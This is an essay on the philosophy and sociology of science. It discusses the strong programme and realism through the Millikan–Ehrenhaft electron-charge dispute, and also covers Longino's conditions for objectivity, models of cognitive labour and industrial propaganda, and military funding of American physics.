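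In 2000 Bloor and David Edge gave the name "zero-sum view" to the assumption that a belief must have either social or cognitive causes, but not both. Lõhkivi (2002) found the same assumption on both sides of the science wars. A reliabilist doesn't need this assumption, since a motive such as the director's can lead people to better evidence.

In his 1992 lecture *Science and Truth*, Papineau partly blamed the quarrel on philosophers who had defended science. Popper held that evidence can refute a theory but never justify believing it, and van Fraassen held something similar about theories of unobservable things. Yet scientists do believe that a virus causes chickenpox and that nuclear fusion powers the Sun. Papineau argued that if evidence cannot account for these beliefs, something else must, and sociologists were ready to suggest politics. He somewhat overstated this, because evidence can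 cause a belief without strictly justifying it, but he was right that the demand for certainty had left room for political explanations. He himself required only that beliefs come from processes that usually lead to the truth in the actual world, even if an evil demon could defeat them.

Papineau argued that people should use science itself to find out which processes these are, since scientific research can show which techniques work in which subjects. He accepted that nobody can therefore vindicate science as a whole from outside it. In practice this is less worrying than it sounds. An engineer can check one thermometer against others, and sometimes find a bad one, without first proving that thermometers in general can be trusted.

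### Millikan and Ehrenhaft

The philosophers who took up Papineau's question argued mostly about one case, a dispute over the electron's charge that Barnes, Bloor and the historian John Henry had discussed in 1996. Salkım (2018) describes the experiment at the centre of this dispute in *Contrastive Evaluation of Explanations in Studies of Scientific Knowledge*. In Chicago, Robert Millikan sprayed oil into a chamber so that a few tiny drops fell through a hole into the space between two metal plates, where they picked up electric charge from the air.

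With the plates switched off, a drop fell at a steady speed, *v*₁, at which air resistance balanced its weight. When Millikan switched them on, the electric field pulled the drop upwards at another steady speed, *v*₂. Because air resistance is proportional to speed, the charge on the drop is

*q* = (*mg*/*E*) × (*v*₁ + *v*₂)/*v*₁,

where *m* is the drop's mass, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *E* the strength of the field.

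Millikan could watch one drop for hours. Now and then it gained or lost charge, which suddenly changed its rising speed. With 5,000 volts across plates 16 millimetres apart, a drop with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre can rise at about 0.04, 0.18 or 0.33 millimetres per second with one, two or three extra electrons, but not at speeds in between. In 1913 Millikan published results for 58 drops and gave the electron's charge as 1.592 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. This is about 0.6 per cent too low, mainly because he used a slightly wrong figure for the viscosity of air.

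In Vienna, Felix Ehrenhaft did similar experiments with metal particles much smaller than Millikan's drops. From 1910 he reported charges well below Millikan's unit, which he called subelectrons, and found no smallest charge. He also reworked some of Millikan's early data and found widely scattered charges.

Neither man could weigh anything so small, so they calculated the mass from the falling speed and an assumed density. The calculated mass is inversely proportional to the square root of that density. Ehrenhaft assumed the density of solid metal. If a silver particle was a loose clump with a quarter of that density, his method would have given half its true charge. His critics suspected an error of this kind.

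Millikan told his readers that the 58 drops were all those he had studied over 60 days, but the historian Gerald Holton found many more in the notebooks he read for *Subelectrons, Presuppositions, and the Millikan-Ehrenhaft Dispute* (1978). Salkım recounts that Millikan had set some results aside, explaining little more than that something had gone wrong. Allan Franklin, who later criticised Collins over gravitational waves, found that the missing drops would have given nearly the same charge. Franklin's calculation shows that Millikan did not get his number by choosing his drops, though it does not excuse what he told his readers.

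Holton thought that nobody had properly refuted Ehrenhaft, and that the dispute faded as Millikan's view succeeded elsewhere. Interest in Ehrenhaft lasted at least until September 1932, when an American magazine published *An Interesting Experiment in Weighing the Electron and What It May Mean*. But most physicists had reasons to side with Millikan that did not depend on his oil-drop experiments. Max Planck had calculated an elementary charge of 1.56 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs from the light that hot bodies give off, and in 1908 Ernest Rutherford and Hans Geiger got 1.55 × 10⁻¹⁹ from the particles that radium emits.

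### Does the electron drop out?

In 1999 Bloor wrote that "we believe" Millikan got it basically right, and that electrons therefore helped cause Millikan's belief in them. But electrons also acted on Ehrenhaft's apparatus, and he drew the opposite conclusion. Bloor argued that a sociologist needs something that differed between the two men to explain why they disagreed. The electron was common to both, so it "drops out of the story".

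His reasoning is sound for questions of the form "why this rather than that?", whose answers philosophers call contrastive explanations. If the same rain falls on two houses and only one leaks, the rain does not explain why that house leaks and the other does not, even though neither would leak in dry weather.

In *Realism and the strong program* (2005), the British philosopher Tim Lewens welcomed much of the strong programme. He accepted that all beliefs have causes and that true and false beliefs may have the same kinds of cause. One of his examples was the Ames room, a lopsided room that looks like an ordinary box through a peephole. If one person looks into an ordinary room and another, with equally good eyesight, looks into an Ames room, both believe they are seeing a box. The second person is wrong, but the same account of eyes and brains explains both beliefs. Lewens also pointed out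 that reliability can depend on other people, since believing what you hear is a reliable policy only where enough people tell the truth.

Lewens disagreed with Bloor about what can be left out when explaining why people's beliefs differ. Suppose that Bigfoot, the large ape-like creature of North American legend, is hiding in a cave. Jim goes in and sees it, while John stays outside and sleeps. We have to mention Bigfoot to explain why Jim believes it is in the cave and John does not. Lewens thought that scientific communities also often disagree because one has encountered a part of the world that the other has not.

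Kusch replied that Barnes and Bloor had already allowed for this in 1982. He changed the story to make it more like the dispute in physics. In his version, Jim and John have both searched the region and never seen Bigfoot. Jim has found droppings that he attributes to Bigfoot, and John has examined them and attributes them to something else. Even if Bigfoot exists, that does not explain why they disagree about the droppings. In Kusch's view, Millikan and Ehrenhaft were in this position because they shared their data and recalculated each other's results.

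Millikan and Ehrenhaft did share data, but they had not made the same observations. Millikan watched round drops of oil whose density he knew, and Ehrenhaft watched bits of metal that may have been loose clumps. If the metal bits were clumps, a physical difference between them and the oil drops belongs in the explanation of the disagreement, even though the electron does not. The electron does belong in the explanation of why nearly all physicists in 1925 believed that charge comes in units. If there were no unit, the speeds of Millikan's drops would not have changed in equal steps, and Planck and Rutherford would have had no reason to get nearly the same number.

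### Tosh and Kochan

Many historians now write from the "actors' eye view", leaving out scientific knowledge that the people they describe did not have. Tosh (2006), in *Science, truth and history, Part I*, accepted this as a way of telling a story or teaching, but objected to sociologists who said that relativism required it. He also went further than Lewens, arguing that nobody can coherently both follow the strong programme and accept that scientists know things.

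Tosh's argument starts from the fact that something can cause a true belief about itself. In 1897 J. J. Thomson measured how far electric and magnetic fields bend the rays in a vacuum tube. He concluded that the rays consist of particles with a charge of roughly 10¹¹ coulombs per kilogram (the modern figure is 1.76 × 10¹¹). Tosh thought that anyone who accepts the modern figure will want to use it to explain Thomson's belief, since the particles' charge-to-mass ratio determined how far the rays bent. Subelectrons cannot explain Ehrenhaft's belief in the same way, because they don't exist. Tosh concluded that true and false beliefs need different explanations, which breaks the rule of symmetry.

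Hacking had argued that nobody should explain a belief by saying it is true. A historian can list all the reasons cosmologists accepted the Big Bang, and the truth of the theory will not be one of them. Tosh answered that Hacking had confused justification with explanation. Cosmologists could not offer the truth of the theory as a reason for accepting it, but the Big Bang may still have caused their belief, for instance by leaving behind the faint radiation that astronomers detected in the 1960s. The same reply works against Collins, who thought it circular to explain the outcome of the ether dispute by the truth of relativity.

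Tosh showed that historians may use modern physics to explain old beliefs, but not that they must give up symmetry to do so. Bloor's rule requires the same types of cause for true and false beliefs, and physical things acted on both Millikan's and Ehrenhaft's instruments. The unit of charge determined the steps in the speed of Millikan's drops. The structure of the metal particles, if the critics were right, lowered Ehrenhaft's results. Millikan's belief was about one of its causes, while Ehrenhaft's was about something that did not exist. That difference matters for deciding which of them made a discovery, and a historian can point it out without using a new type of cause.

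Jeff Kochan defended the strong programme against Lewens and Tosh in *Contrastive Explanation and the 'Strong Programme' in the Sociology of Scientific Knowledge* (2010). He thought they had misunderstood its method. As Kusch reports his argument, a sociologist can treat a scientific claim as a topic, asking why people believe it, or as a resource, using it to explain something else, but she must not do both in one explanation. She cannot, for example, use Bigfoot to explain why Jim believes he saw Bigfoot. Kochan took Bloor's "electrons" to mean only whatever natural causes produced Millikan's and Ehrenhaft's data. He thought that our own tradition compels us to interpret those data as Millikan did, and that the world has no single structure for physicists to discover.

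Kochan's rule is sensible when the only evidence for a thing is the belief that needs explaining, but otherwise it is too strict. If a neighbour believes that a fox took her hens, and there are paw prints and a photograph, we can reasonably explain her belief by the fox. Physicists today have plenty of other evidence for electrons, so a historian who uses electrons to explain Millikan's results is not relying on Millikan's word that they exist. Kusch also objected that if our tradition compels us to believe in electrons, it is unclear how sociologists escape the compulsion, and whether the rest of us may go back to talking about electrons once the sociologists have finished.

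Kochan did not speak for the whole school either. *Inaccurate Ambitions and Missing Methodologies* (2018), written from an Edinburgh standpoint, objected that his 2017 book on Heidegger and the sociology of science did not represent the programme.

### Kusch's attempt at peace

In 2017 Kusch tried to settle the dispute by separating several views that are all called realism. He took his definition of scientific realism from Stathis Psillos and compared each of its claims with what the Edinburgh sociologists had written.

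| Claim | Attitude of Barnes and Bloor |
|---|---|
| A world exists independently of minds | They accept it |
| Rocks, trees, electrons and bacilli are things, as people assume in everyday life | They talk this way, except about the claim they are studying |
| The world has one definite structure of natural kinds | They reject it |
| Mature theories are approximately true, because they correspond to the facts | They reject perfect correspondence, which few realists claim |
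| Evidence strongly supports theories that predict successfully | They credit success to the whole theory, not to each of its terms |

The sociologists are bolder realists about society. They explain beliefs by classes, interests and institutions, which nobody can see. They do not add that other ways of dividing up society would be just as good. They also rely on natural science. A sociologist who studies Millikan's claims about the electron takes gravity, atoms and electric currents for granted, because she questions only one claim at a time. Barnes and Bloor, in their book with Henry, even took a side in a dispute among psychologists and philosophers about how far people's theories affect what they perceive.

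Kusch admitted that some passages conflict with his proposed reconciliation. Barnes wrote in 1981 that his reading of Hesse's network model was "uncompromisingly 'instrumentalist'". Bloor denied that every term in a successful theory must match something in the world. But he also wrote that particular experiences prompt people to talk about these electrons or those microbes, which suggests that the words are connected to the world, if only indirectly. Kusch concluded that Barnes and Bloor waver between rejecting scientific realism outright and coming surprisingly close to it. His reading is convincing, and it suggests that both Tosh and Kochan could find support in Barnes and Bloor's writings.

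### Who decides what is reliable?

In 1999 Bloor wrote that nobody can absolutely prove one theory better than another, and that "there are only locally credible reasons". Lewens thought this conclusion did not follow, because a method can be reliable even if its users cannot prove that it is, just as the pottery expert can be right without knowing how. Kusch disagreed because he doubted that reliability is a natural fact.

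He used a version of a story that, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman made famous in 1976. Jones looks at a barn from a distance and believes it is a barn. Some of the other "barns" in the area are only painted fronts, which look the same from the road. Jones's county has ten barns and one front, so his method is right 91 per cent of the time. The province around it has ten barns and 90 fronts, so there the method is right only 10 per cent of the time. In the state as a whole, real barns outnumber fronts again. The method is therefore reliable or unreliable depending on which area somebody chooses. Kusch, who took the argument from Brandom, concluded that reliability "needs a human calibration".

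The argument shows that "Jones's method is reliable" is incomplete until somebody names an area. It doesn't show that the completed statement depends on anyone's opinion, because Jones cannot decide how many barns in his chosen province are real.

In *Inferentialism and knowledge*, Zalabardo (2017) argues that Brandom's problem does not affect an account of knowledge based on conditional probabilities. The reason may be that only the mixture of barns and painted fronts changes from one area to the next. Jones says "barn" when he faces either one, so he cannot tell them apart anywhere. In the county he is just lucky that fronts are rare. If reliability means the ability to tell things apart, the choice of area matters much less, though somebody still has to specify which things Jones needs to distinguish.

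Aircraft are a better test of Kusch's argument than barns, because the choice of accident figure has consequences. In 2025 African airlines had far more accidents per flight than airlines worldwide, and those of north Asia had far fewer. An insurer and a nervous passenger may reasonably use different figures to judge the same flight. People also have to decide how much risk is acceptable. But each of these three figures comes from counting accidents, and people can agree on all of them while disagreeing about which to use.

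Communities with different standards can also use crashes to compare their methods. One country might certify its aircraft by loading the wings until they break, while another consults an oracle. People in both countries can recognise a wreck without any theory of lift. If the aircraft approved by the oracle crashed 100 times as often, its followers would have a reason to change their method, provided Shapin was right that everyone has an interest in predicting and controlling nature.

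Infections are harder to use in this way, because most unvaccinated children stay well in a year without an outbreak. People need a fair comparison to see what a vaccine does, and the oracle's followers may never have thought of assigning children to groups at random. They could learn why random assignment matters from the 1954 polio trial, in which unvaccinated volunteers caught polio more often than children whose parents had refused. They wouldn't need a theory of immunity to see from this result that comparing people who choose differently can mislead.

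This check cannot persuade somebody who thinks that past crashes are no evidence about future ones. Papineau had already conceded this when he said that nobody can vindicate science from outside, but sociologists cannot consistently raise this objection, because they also learn from the past. The check also cannot decide between theories that predict the same observations, such as Bohm's theory and standard quantum mechanics.

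### What still divides them

Barnes called the idea that science progresses by converging on the truth a myth dear to many realists. Bloor argued that because historians have always found rivals to past theories, rivals to today's best theories will probably appear too. Kusch calls this an optimistic induction, because Bloor used it to show that sociologists can study any theory and did not conclude that people should stop believing current ones. Some realists, such as Howard Sankey, no longer claim that scientific progress is inevitable.

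However, rivals do not always last. In the 1970s physicists had a new reason to look for charges smaller than the electron's, because quarks have one-third or two-thirds of that charge. The niobium ball that persuaded Hacking that electrons are real was part of one such search. The Stanford team reported some fractional charges, but nobody could confirm them. Others at Stanford later automated Millikan's experiment and checked tens of millions of drops without finding any. Anyone who had found a free quark would have become famous, so ambition cannot explain why they found none.

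Measurements of the electron's charge have clearly converged, but it is less clear that descriptions of the electron have. Thomson imagined a tiny charged body, while Dirac described something that obeys a wave equation. A realist who thinks the descriptions are also getting closer to the truth still disagrees with Barnes.

They also disagree about natural kinds. Bloor thought that nature is indefinitely complex and that every classification simplifies it, so none is uniquely correct. When critics objected that Marie Curie had discovered radium, he answered, according to Lõhkivi, that she had constructed the concept of radium and used it to find the element in nature. The history of radioactivity partly supports him. By 1913 chemists knew that they could not separate thorium from a substance called ionium, although half of any sample of thorium decays in 14 billion years and half of any sample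 of ionium in about 75,000. They could have counted these as two elements, but in the early 1920s they agreed to define an element by the charge on its nucleus, which made ionium a form of thorium. Which atoms have 90 units of charge did not depend on their choice of definition. Realists such as John Dupré, who think that the world allows several good classifications, can accept all of this, but realists who believe in a single correct classification cannot.

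The deepest disagreement is about standards that hold for every community. In *Relativism in the Philosophy of Science* (2021), Kusch argues that relativists with a defensible position deny that a scientific result can be absolutely true or absolutely justified, but do not think that anything goes. He had written in 2017 that a reason needs a context to have meaning, but can spread to other contexts until everybody accepts it. For such a relativist, a standard becomes universal by spreading, whereas a realist thinks that a method can be reliable even for people who have never heard of it. In 1700 no community tested treatments by randomly assigning patients to groups, but a doctor who did so with enough patients could have found out whether bleeding cured pneumonia.

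## How communities can be influenced and still be objective, 1990 to the present

Reliabilists judge a belief by the process that produced it, and in science that process usually involves many people. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), the American philosopher Helen Longino argued that a community can be objective even when social values affect how its members read the evidence. Other philosophers have since used mathematical models to work out when ambition and money help a community find the truth and when they mislead it.

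### Longino's four conditions

Longino pointed out that observations support a hypothesis only in combination with other beliefs, which she called background assumptions. For example, archaeologists have found chipped stones near the remains of early human ancestors. Those who assume that hunting by men drove human evolution will take the stones as evidence of hunting, while those who assume that gathering by women drove it may decide that the stones were tools for digging up and preparing plants. Ideas about men and women can therefore affect what an honest and careful archaeologist concludes.

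Physicists need background assumptions too. Weber's critics assumed that a gravitational wave makes a metal cylinder ring much as an electrical push does. But this assumption has no obvious connection to politics, which may be why social values seem to affect physics less than archaeology.

Popper thought that mutual criticism makes science objective, but people rarely criticise an assumption they all share. Longino therefore wanted communities to include people with different assumptions. Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* lists her four conditions for effective criticism:

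1. The community has established places for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
2. Critics appeal to public standards that the community shares.
3. The community responds to criticism, so that its beliefs can change.
4. Qualified people have equal intellectual authority, so nobody wins an argument by being powerful.

American physics after the Second World War did badly on Longino's fourth condition. In a lecture, the historian David Kaiser (2020) reported that women had earned about a sixth of undergraduate physics degrees in the 1930s but only about 4 per cent in the decades after the war. He also found an advertisement for a physics instructor job at the US Naval Academy that was open only to applicants who were "white male and an American citizen". Yet physicists in these years developed quantum electrodynamics and began the measurements of the electron that agree with it so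 well. A community can evidently fail one of Longino's conditions and still be very accurate, at least when its prejudices have little to do with the assumptions its work depends on. The same prejudices would do more harm in the study of human evolution, where they are more likely to affect those assumptions.

Meeting all four conditions doesn't guarantee success either. Criticism makes a theory of the wing more reliable partly because critics can measure lift in a wind tunnel. Page (2025), in *Theology as social knowledge*, recommends that Christian theologians adopt similar norms. Theologians who did so might argue better, but they would still lack a comparable test to settle their arguments.

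Longino allowed for this in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). She required a claim to fit its object well enough for people to carry out their projects, and she called this fit "conformation". A map, for instance, may conform to a coastline in some respects but not others.

Philip Kitcher, a British philosopher working in the United States, debated the book with Longino that year. He agreed that people need different maps for different purposes, but insisted that accurate ones never contradict each other. A Mercator map makes Greenland look about as large as Africa, while an equal-area map shows it at about a fourteenth of Africa's size. These maps do not conflict, because anyone who understands both projections can work out Greenland's true area from either. Kitcher thought that if two theories contradict each other, at least one is wrong somewhere, however much criticism both have survived.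 Longino replied that nobody knows in advance whether scientists can always combine their successful accounts of a complicated subject into one consistent picture, so philosophers should leave the question open.

Kitcher is right that two contradictory theories cannot both be entirely true. But a community may have good reasons to keep working on both, as he himself had shown.

### Chemists who want a prize

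Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study it with X-rays, or guess at its structure and build models, as Francis Crick and James Watson did with DNA. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising. If each chemist picks the more promising method, they will all use X-rays, and nobody will find the structure if that method cannot work.

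In one version of the model, the probability that *n* chemists succeed with a method is

*p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)),

where *p* is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited effort and *k* measures how much difference each chemist makes. Every additional chemist helps less than the one before. Kitcher assumed that the two methods cannot both succeed, so he could add their probabilities. He gave no figures, but suppose that there are ten chemists, that *p* is 0.5 for X-rays and 0.4 for models, and that *k* is 0.5 for both:

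| Chemists using X-rays | Chemists building models | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 49.7% |
| 6 | 4 | 82.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 82.6% |

Now suppose that the chemists care only about winning a prize, and that everyone using the successful method is equally likely to get it. With all ten using X-rays, each has a 5 per cent chance. A chemist who switched to models would have that method to herself and a 16 per cent chance. Others have the same reason to switch, until six are using X-rays and four are building models. A fifth chemist who switched would reduce her own chance from 7.9 to 7.3 per cent, so no one else does. This division of the community, which results from ambition alone, is within a percentage point of the best possible result.

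Truth-seekers could do as well if each cared about what the community discovers rather than about being right herself. Kitcher considered this a more altruistic ideal than the one philosophers usually have in mind.

Ambition works less well when a method is nearly hopeless until enough people use it. Nobody then gains by switching to it alone, so a large community can get stuck using X-rays. A laboratory director who can move a whole team at once may solve this problem. Viola (2015) similarly argues in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that institutions inside and outside science help determine how scientists divide their efforts.

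Kitcher thought that national loyalty or devotion to a political cause could also spread scientists across several theories. If so, an external influence can make a science more reliable even if it makes some scientists less reasonable. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move a continent. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway. His persistence benefited geology whatever his motives were, since evidence from the sea floor persuaded most geologists of the theory in the 1960s.

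### Sharing results

In Kitcher's model everyone can recognise the right answer once somebody finds it. Doctors comparing two treatments can rarely recognise the better one so easily, because some patients recover on the worse one. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman adapted a model from economics to study how scientists reach agreement in such cases.

Suppose an old treatment cures 50 per cent of patients and a new one cures 55 per cent. The scientists know the old treatment's cure rate, but they don't know whether the new one's is 55 or 45 per cent. They start with different degrees of confidence in the new treatment. In each round, every scientist gives ten patients the treatment she thinks is better and shares her results with the colleagues she is connected to. They all then use Bayes' rule to revise their confidence, multiplying the odds that the new treatment is better by 11/9 for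 each patient it cures and by 9/11 for each patient it doesn't.

The scientists often settle on the new treatment. But if a run of misleading results leads them all to prefer the old one, nobody tests the new one again, and they never discover that it is better. Zollman found that scientists with fewer connections can be more likely to reach the truth, because misleading results then discourage fewer of them at once. Having fewer connections helps only when the problem is hard, as it is when the two treatments are nearly equally good.

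In *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018) added policy makers, who learn from the scientists but do no research, and a propagandist who wants them to prefer the worse treatment. They modelled the propagandist on the American tobacco industry. In December 1953, months after researchers had shown that cigarette tar causes cancer in mice, the heads of the big tobacco companies agreed to use research to counter such findings. The following year, the research committee they had set up sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet emphasising studies that favoured smoking.

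One of the propagandist's tactics is to pass on independent scientists' genuine results, but only those that suit him. He has plenty to choose from, since the better treatment will cure fewer than five people in about 26 per cent of ten-patient trials. Suppose that it cures 7, 6, 6, 5 and 3 patients in five trials. An undecided person who saw all five results would become 69 per cent confident in the new treatment. If she had heard of only one trial, with six cures, and the propagandist sent her the one with three, her confidence would fall to 40 per cent.

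In many of the simulations the policy makers became almost certain of the false theory while the scientists became almost certain of the true one. Policy makers were harder to mislead if they consulted more scientists, or if the scientists ran larger trials. With 1,000 patients in each trial, fewer than one trial in 1,000 would favour the old treatment. But adding scientists to the community could make policy makers easier to mislead, because it gave the propagandist more misleading results to pass on. A long scientific debate could also help the propagandist, although it can protect the scientists from settling on the wrong theory.

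He can also pay for his own trials and publish only the ones he likes. If he has enough money for 1,000 patients, one large trial would almost certainly favour the new treatment. But if he runs 1,000 trials of one patient each, the treatment will fail in about 450 of them, and he can publish only those. Nobody would take one-patient trials seriously, but trials of ten patients work on the same principle. Weatherall and colleagues also found that a journalist who always reports one result from each side, to be fair, makes policy makers slower to accept the truth.

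The policy makers in these models are unusually trusting and never ask who chose the results they see. The models therefore show that genuine data can mislead people who reason well, but they do not measure how much the tobacco companies delayed action on smoking. Weatherall and colleagues acknowledge that smoking was part of the culture and that the companies made large political contributions. Since then, O'Connor and the philosopher David Freeborn have modelled what they call industrial distraction, in which a company pays for sound research into other causes of the harm its product does. Tobacco companies, for instance, supported research on stress and heredity.

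### Choosing whom to fund

Companies can mislead scientists as well as policy makers. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) studied how companies can bias scientists without hiding results or corrupting anyone. Their example is a group of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. In the late 1970s many cardiologists thought these drugs would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown at Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could be dangerous, and his group tested them by counting deaths. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle instead measured how much a drug reduced the irregular beats, which took days or weeks rather than years.

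Drug companies mostly funded researchers who used the quicker measure. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began more rigorous tests, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth had held the same views before he took their money, but the money helped him publish a great deal and become influential. By 1986 even some researchers without industry funding were using the quicker measure.

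In 1989 a large randomised trial reported on two of the drugs. It had enrolled only patients whose irregular beats the drugs could suppress. After about ten months, 7.7 per cent of the patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 3.0 per cent of those taking a placebo. The drugs suppressed irregular beats, which was the effect the companies had measured, but they also killed people. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs caused tens of thousands of deaths, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

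They adapted Zollman's model to show that nobody need have been corrupt. In their version, funding has no direct effect on anyone's beliefs. Twenty researchers use slightly different methods, some of which make the worse treatment look better than it is. A company pays for extra trials by researchers whose methods favour its drug. These researchers then produce more of the evidence and train more of the newcomers, who copy their methods. If every researcher runs 75 trials in a round and one of them gets money for another 100, her chance of training the next newcomer rises from about 5 per cent to about 11 per cent.

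The more the company spent, the less often the community settled on the better treatment. Public funding made this worse if the agency supported the most productive researchers, because the company had already made the researchers it favoured productive. Public funding helped if the agency ignored company-funded work when it compared applicants.

These results are awkward for Longino and Kitcher, who both recommend variety, because the company can select among researchers only if they use different methods. Longino's conditions might not have prevented the disaster, because they cover how people argue about evidence and not who can afford to produce it. Cardiologists had journals and conferences, and dissenters took part in them, although the organisers of one important conference gave them no chance to speak. Counting deaths was slow and expensive, and Lown's side had too little evidence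 until somebody paid for the counting. Variety did help in the end, because the 1989 trial measured deaths. Many industry-funded researchers had leading roles in that trial, which supports the view that they were honest.

### Military money and American physics

After the Second World War, American physicists depended on their armed forces even more than these cardiologists depended on drug companies. Paul Forman studied the consequences in a 1987 article, and Kaiser reports his figures. American spending on basic physics research grew 25-fold in about 15 years, starting just before the war. In 1949, 96 per cent of the money came from defence-related agencies, including the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for nuclear weapons. By 1954 the share was 98 per cent, although the government had founded a civilian National Science Foundation in 1950.

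Forman argued that military funding had turned physicists away from understanding nature and towards techniques the armed forces could use, while they still believed they chose their own problems. The historian Daniel Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics*, replied that physics had flourished and become more diverse. Military agencies paid for electronics, but also for particle physics, which had little obvious military use. He thought physicists had largely kept their intellectual independence. Historians still dispute whether military funding distorted physics, as Audra Wolfe notes in Berfrois.

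The history of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, helps to distinguish the direction of physics from its content. During the Second World War, Charles Townes designed radar at Bell Laboratories. The military wanted a set that used waves 1.25 centimetres long, which give sharper pictures than longer waves. Townes warned that water vapour might absorb these waves, and it did, so the radar was of little use. Physicists then used the surplus equipment to study molecules such as ammonia, which absorbs waves of almost the same length. In 1954, with military funding, Townes and his students at Columbia University built the first maser, in which ammonia molecules amplify a microwave by adding their energy to it.

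Military needs explain why Townes had the equipment and money, and why so many physicists joined him in the field. In 1958 the Office of Naval Research asked him to organise the conference that gave the field its name, quantum electronics. Physics Today describes a related argument by the historian Benjamin Wilson. He traced nonlinear optics, the study of how intense light behaves in matter, to plans for shooting down missiles with lasers.

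But the armed forces' needs do not explain the wavelength that ammonia amplifies. Water vapour absorbed the radar waves even though the military badly wanted them to get through. Nikolai Basov and Alexander Prokhorov developed the principle of the maser independently in Moscow. In 1964 two radio astronomers at Bell Laboratories were using a maser, for no military purpose, when they discovered the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang.

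The tobacco companies wanted a particular answer whether or not it was true, but the navy wanted clocks that kept good time, and a false report that they did would have put its own ships at risk. Patrons who will have to rely on a result have a reason to pay for accurate work. That reason is weaker for nuclear missiles, because an air force may benefit from people's belief that its missiles are accurate without ever firing one in war.

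Money and politics can still affect what physicists believe about the world by influencing which questions they don't pursue. After the Second World War, the number of new American doctorates in physics grew twice as fast as the number in all fields. Kaiser argues that teachers with crowded classes spent less time on what quantum mechanics means and more on calculations. David Bohm refused to answer a congressional committee's questions about communism, and Princeton let his contract expire in 1951, so he was working in Brazil when his deterministic theory appeared. Physicists also had technical reasons for ignoring the theory, but crowded classes and politics probably made it easier for them to keep teaching indeterminism as if it were established.

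So Forman was right that military money changed the direction of physics, and it also affected the content of physics by leading physicists to neglect some questions. But neither his evidence nor Kevles's suggests that it changed the results of the experiments physicists did perform.

Physicists also suffered when the government lost interest. In 1993, after the Soviet Union had broken up, Congress cancelled a huge particle collider under construction in Texas. The Wilson Quarterly quotes an opponent of the project who was willing to pay for it in response to a threat but concluded that "we face no such threat". Physicists had hoped to find the Higgs boson with the collider. They found it at CERN in 2012 instead, and the cancellation had no effect on the particle's mass.

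In 2025 the Trump administration proposed to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half and to run only one of LIGO's two detectors. Congress rejected most of the cut to the foundation in January 2026. Losing a detector would have affected the evidence, because physicists rely on seeing the same signal at both sites. They could have looked for confirmation from the detectors in Italy and Japan, but these are less sensitive and would have missed many of the weaker signals. Physicists would therefore have had good reason to believe in fewer gravitational waves, even though just as many would have reached the Earth.

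### Massimi's perspectives

Two books published in 2022 proposed kinds of realism that give society a larger role. In *Perspectival Realism*, Michela Massimi, a philosopher at Edinburgh, defined a scientific perspective as the practice of a real community at a particular time. This includes the community's claims, the instruments and theories it uses to reach them, and its principles for judging whether its methods are reliable. Massimi accepted that nobody can do science without a perspective, but denied that this makes a claim true only for people who share the perspective it came from.

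Massimi discussed models of the atomic nucleus. One model treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid, in which protons and neutrons jostle their neighbours. Physicists can use it to explain how a uranium nucleus stretches and splits in two. In another model, each proton or neutron moves almost freely in its own orbit. This explains why nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons, such as 50 or 82, are unusually stable. A nucleus can't be exactly as both models describe it. Massimi regarded such models as ways to explore what is possible, not as competing descriptions. People working in different perspectives can then check one another's conclusions, and she was a realist about the stable phenomena they identify together. One example is the unit of electric charge, which Thomson, Planck and others approached with different theories and instruments.

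Critics ask how this differs from ordinary realism. If claims that survive checking from several perspectives are true independently of any perspective, a selective realist can accept them and treat the perspectives as the history of how people found them. If their truth depends on a perspective, Massimi faces the old problem of the two airline passengers who both reach Lisbon. She clearly prefers the first view, so her main contribution is an account of how communities with different cultures and equipment can correct each other, which many realists have neglected.

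Two communities with different perspectives may also share a mistake. Their agreement is strong evidence only if they would probably have disagreed had they been wrong. Planck and Rutherford found the unit of charge by such different methods that a fault in one was unlikely to produce the same error in the other. Physicists in several countries who had all learned the Copenhagen interpretation from the same few teachers were much less independent of one another.

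### Chang's activities

In *Realism for Realistic People* (2022), Hasok Chang, a philosopher at Cambridge, treated knowledge mainly as an ability, such as the ability to find one's way by satellite. He called an activity operationally coherent if its parts fit together well enough for people to achieve their aim. For Chang, a statement is true to the extent that people can carry out coherent activities by relying on it, and a thing is real to the extent that they can do so by relying on its existence. He described reality as "mind-framed" but not "mind-controlled", because people supply the concepts and aims but cannot decide what happens when they act.

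This allows for social influence on science, and for more than one successful science. Chang had argued in 2012 that chemists gave up phlogiston too soon. Priestley could use the idea to turn a calx back into metal, and supporters of phlogiston asked why metals resemble each other, among other questions that Lavoisier's followers largely dropped. By Chang's definition, phlogiston seems to have been real to some extent. Many realists consider this a reason to reject the definition, since nothing in Priestley's vessel had all the properties he ascribed to phlogiston.

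Chang's account also has difficulty explaining the success of science. Realists usually say that aircraft fly as predicted because aerodynamics is roughly true. If "true" means only that people can act successfully by relying on the theory, this amounts to saying that the theory works because it works. Chang can reply that each success has its own explanation and that success in general needs no further one. For a wing, the explanation is that friction matters only in a thin layer of air near its surface. This is a good explanation, but it describes how air behaves whether or not anybody relies on the description, so it is true in the ordinary realist's sense.

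Another objection is that activities with no basis in fact can also achieve their aims. An astrologer may rely on statements about Saturn to comfort her clients, and succeed. Chang could answer that the comfort does not depend on those statements. To check this, somebody could secretly give half the clients horoscopes drawn up for other people. If they felt as comforted as the other clients, the position of Saturn would have made no difference.
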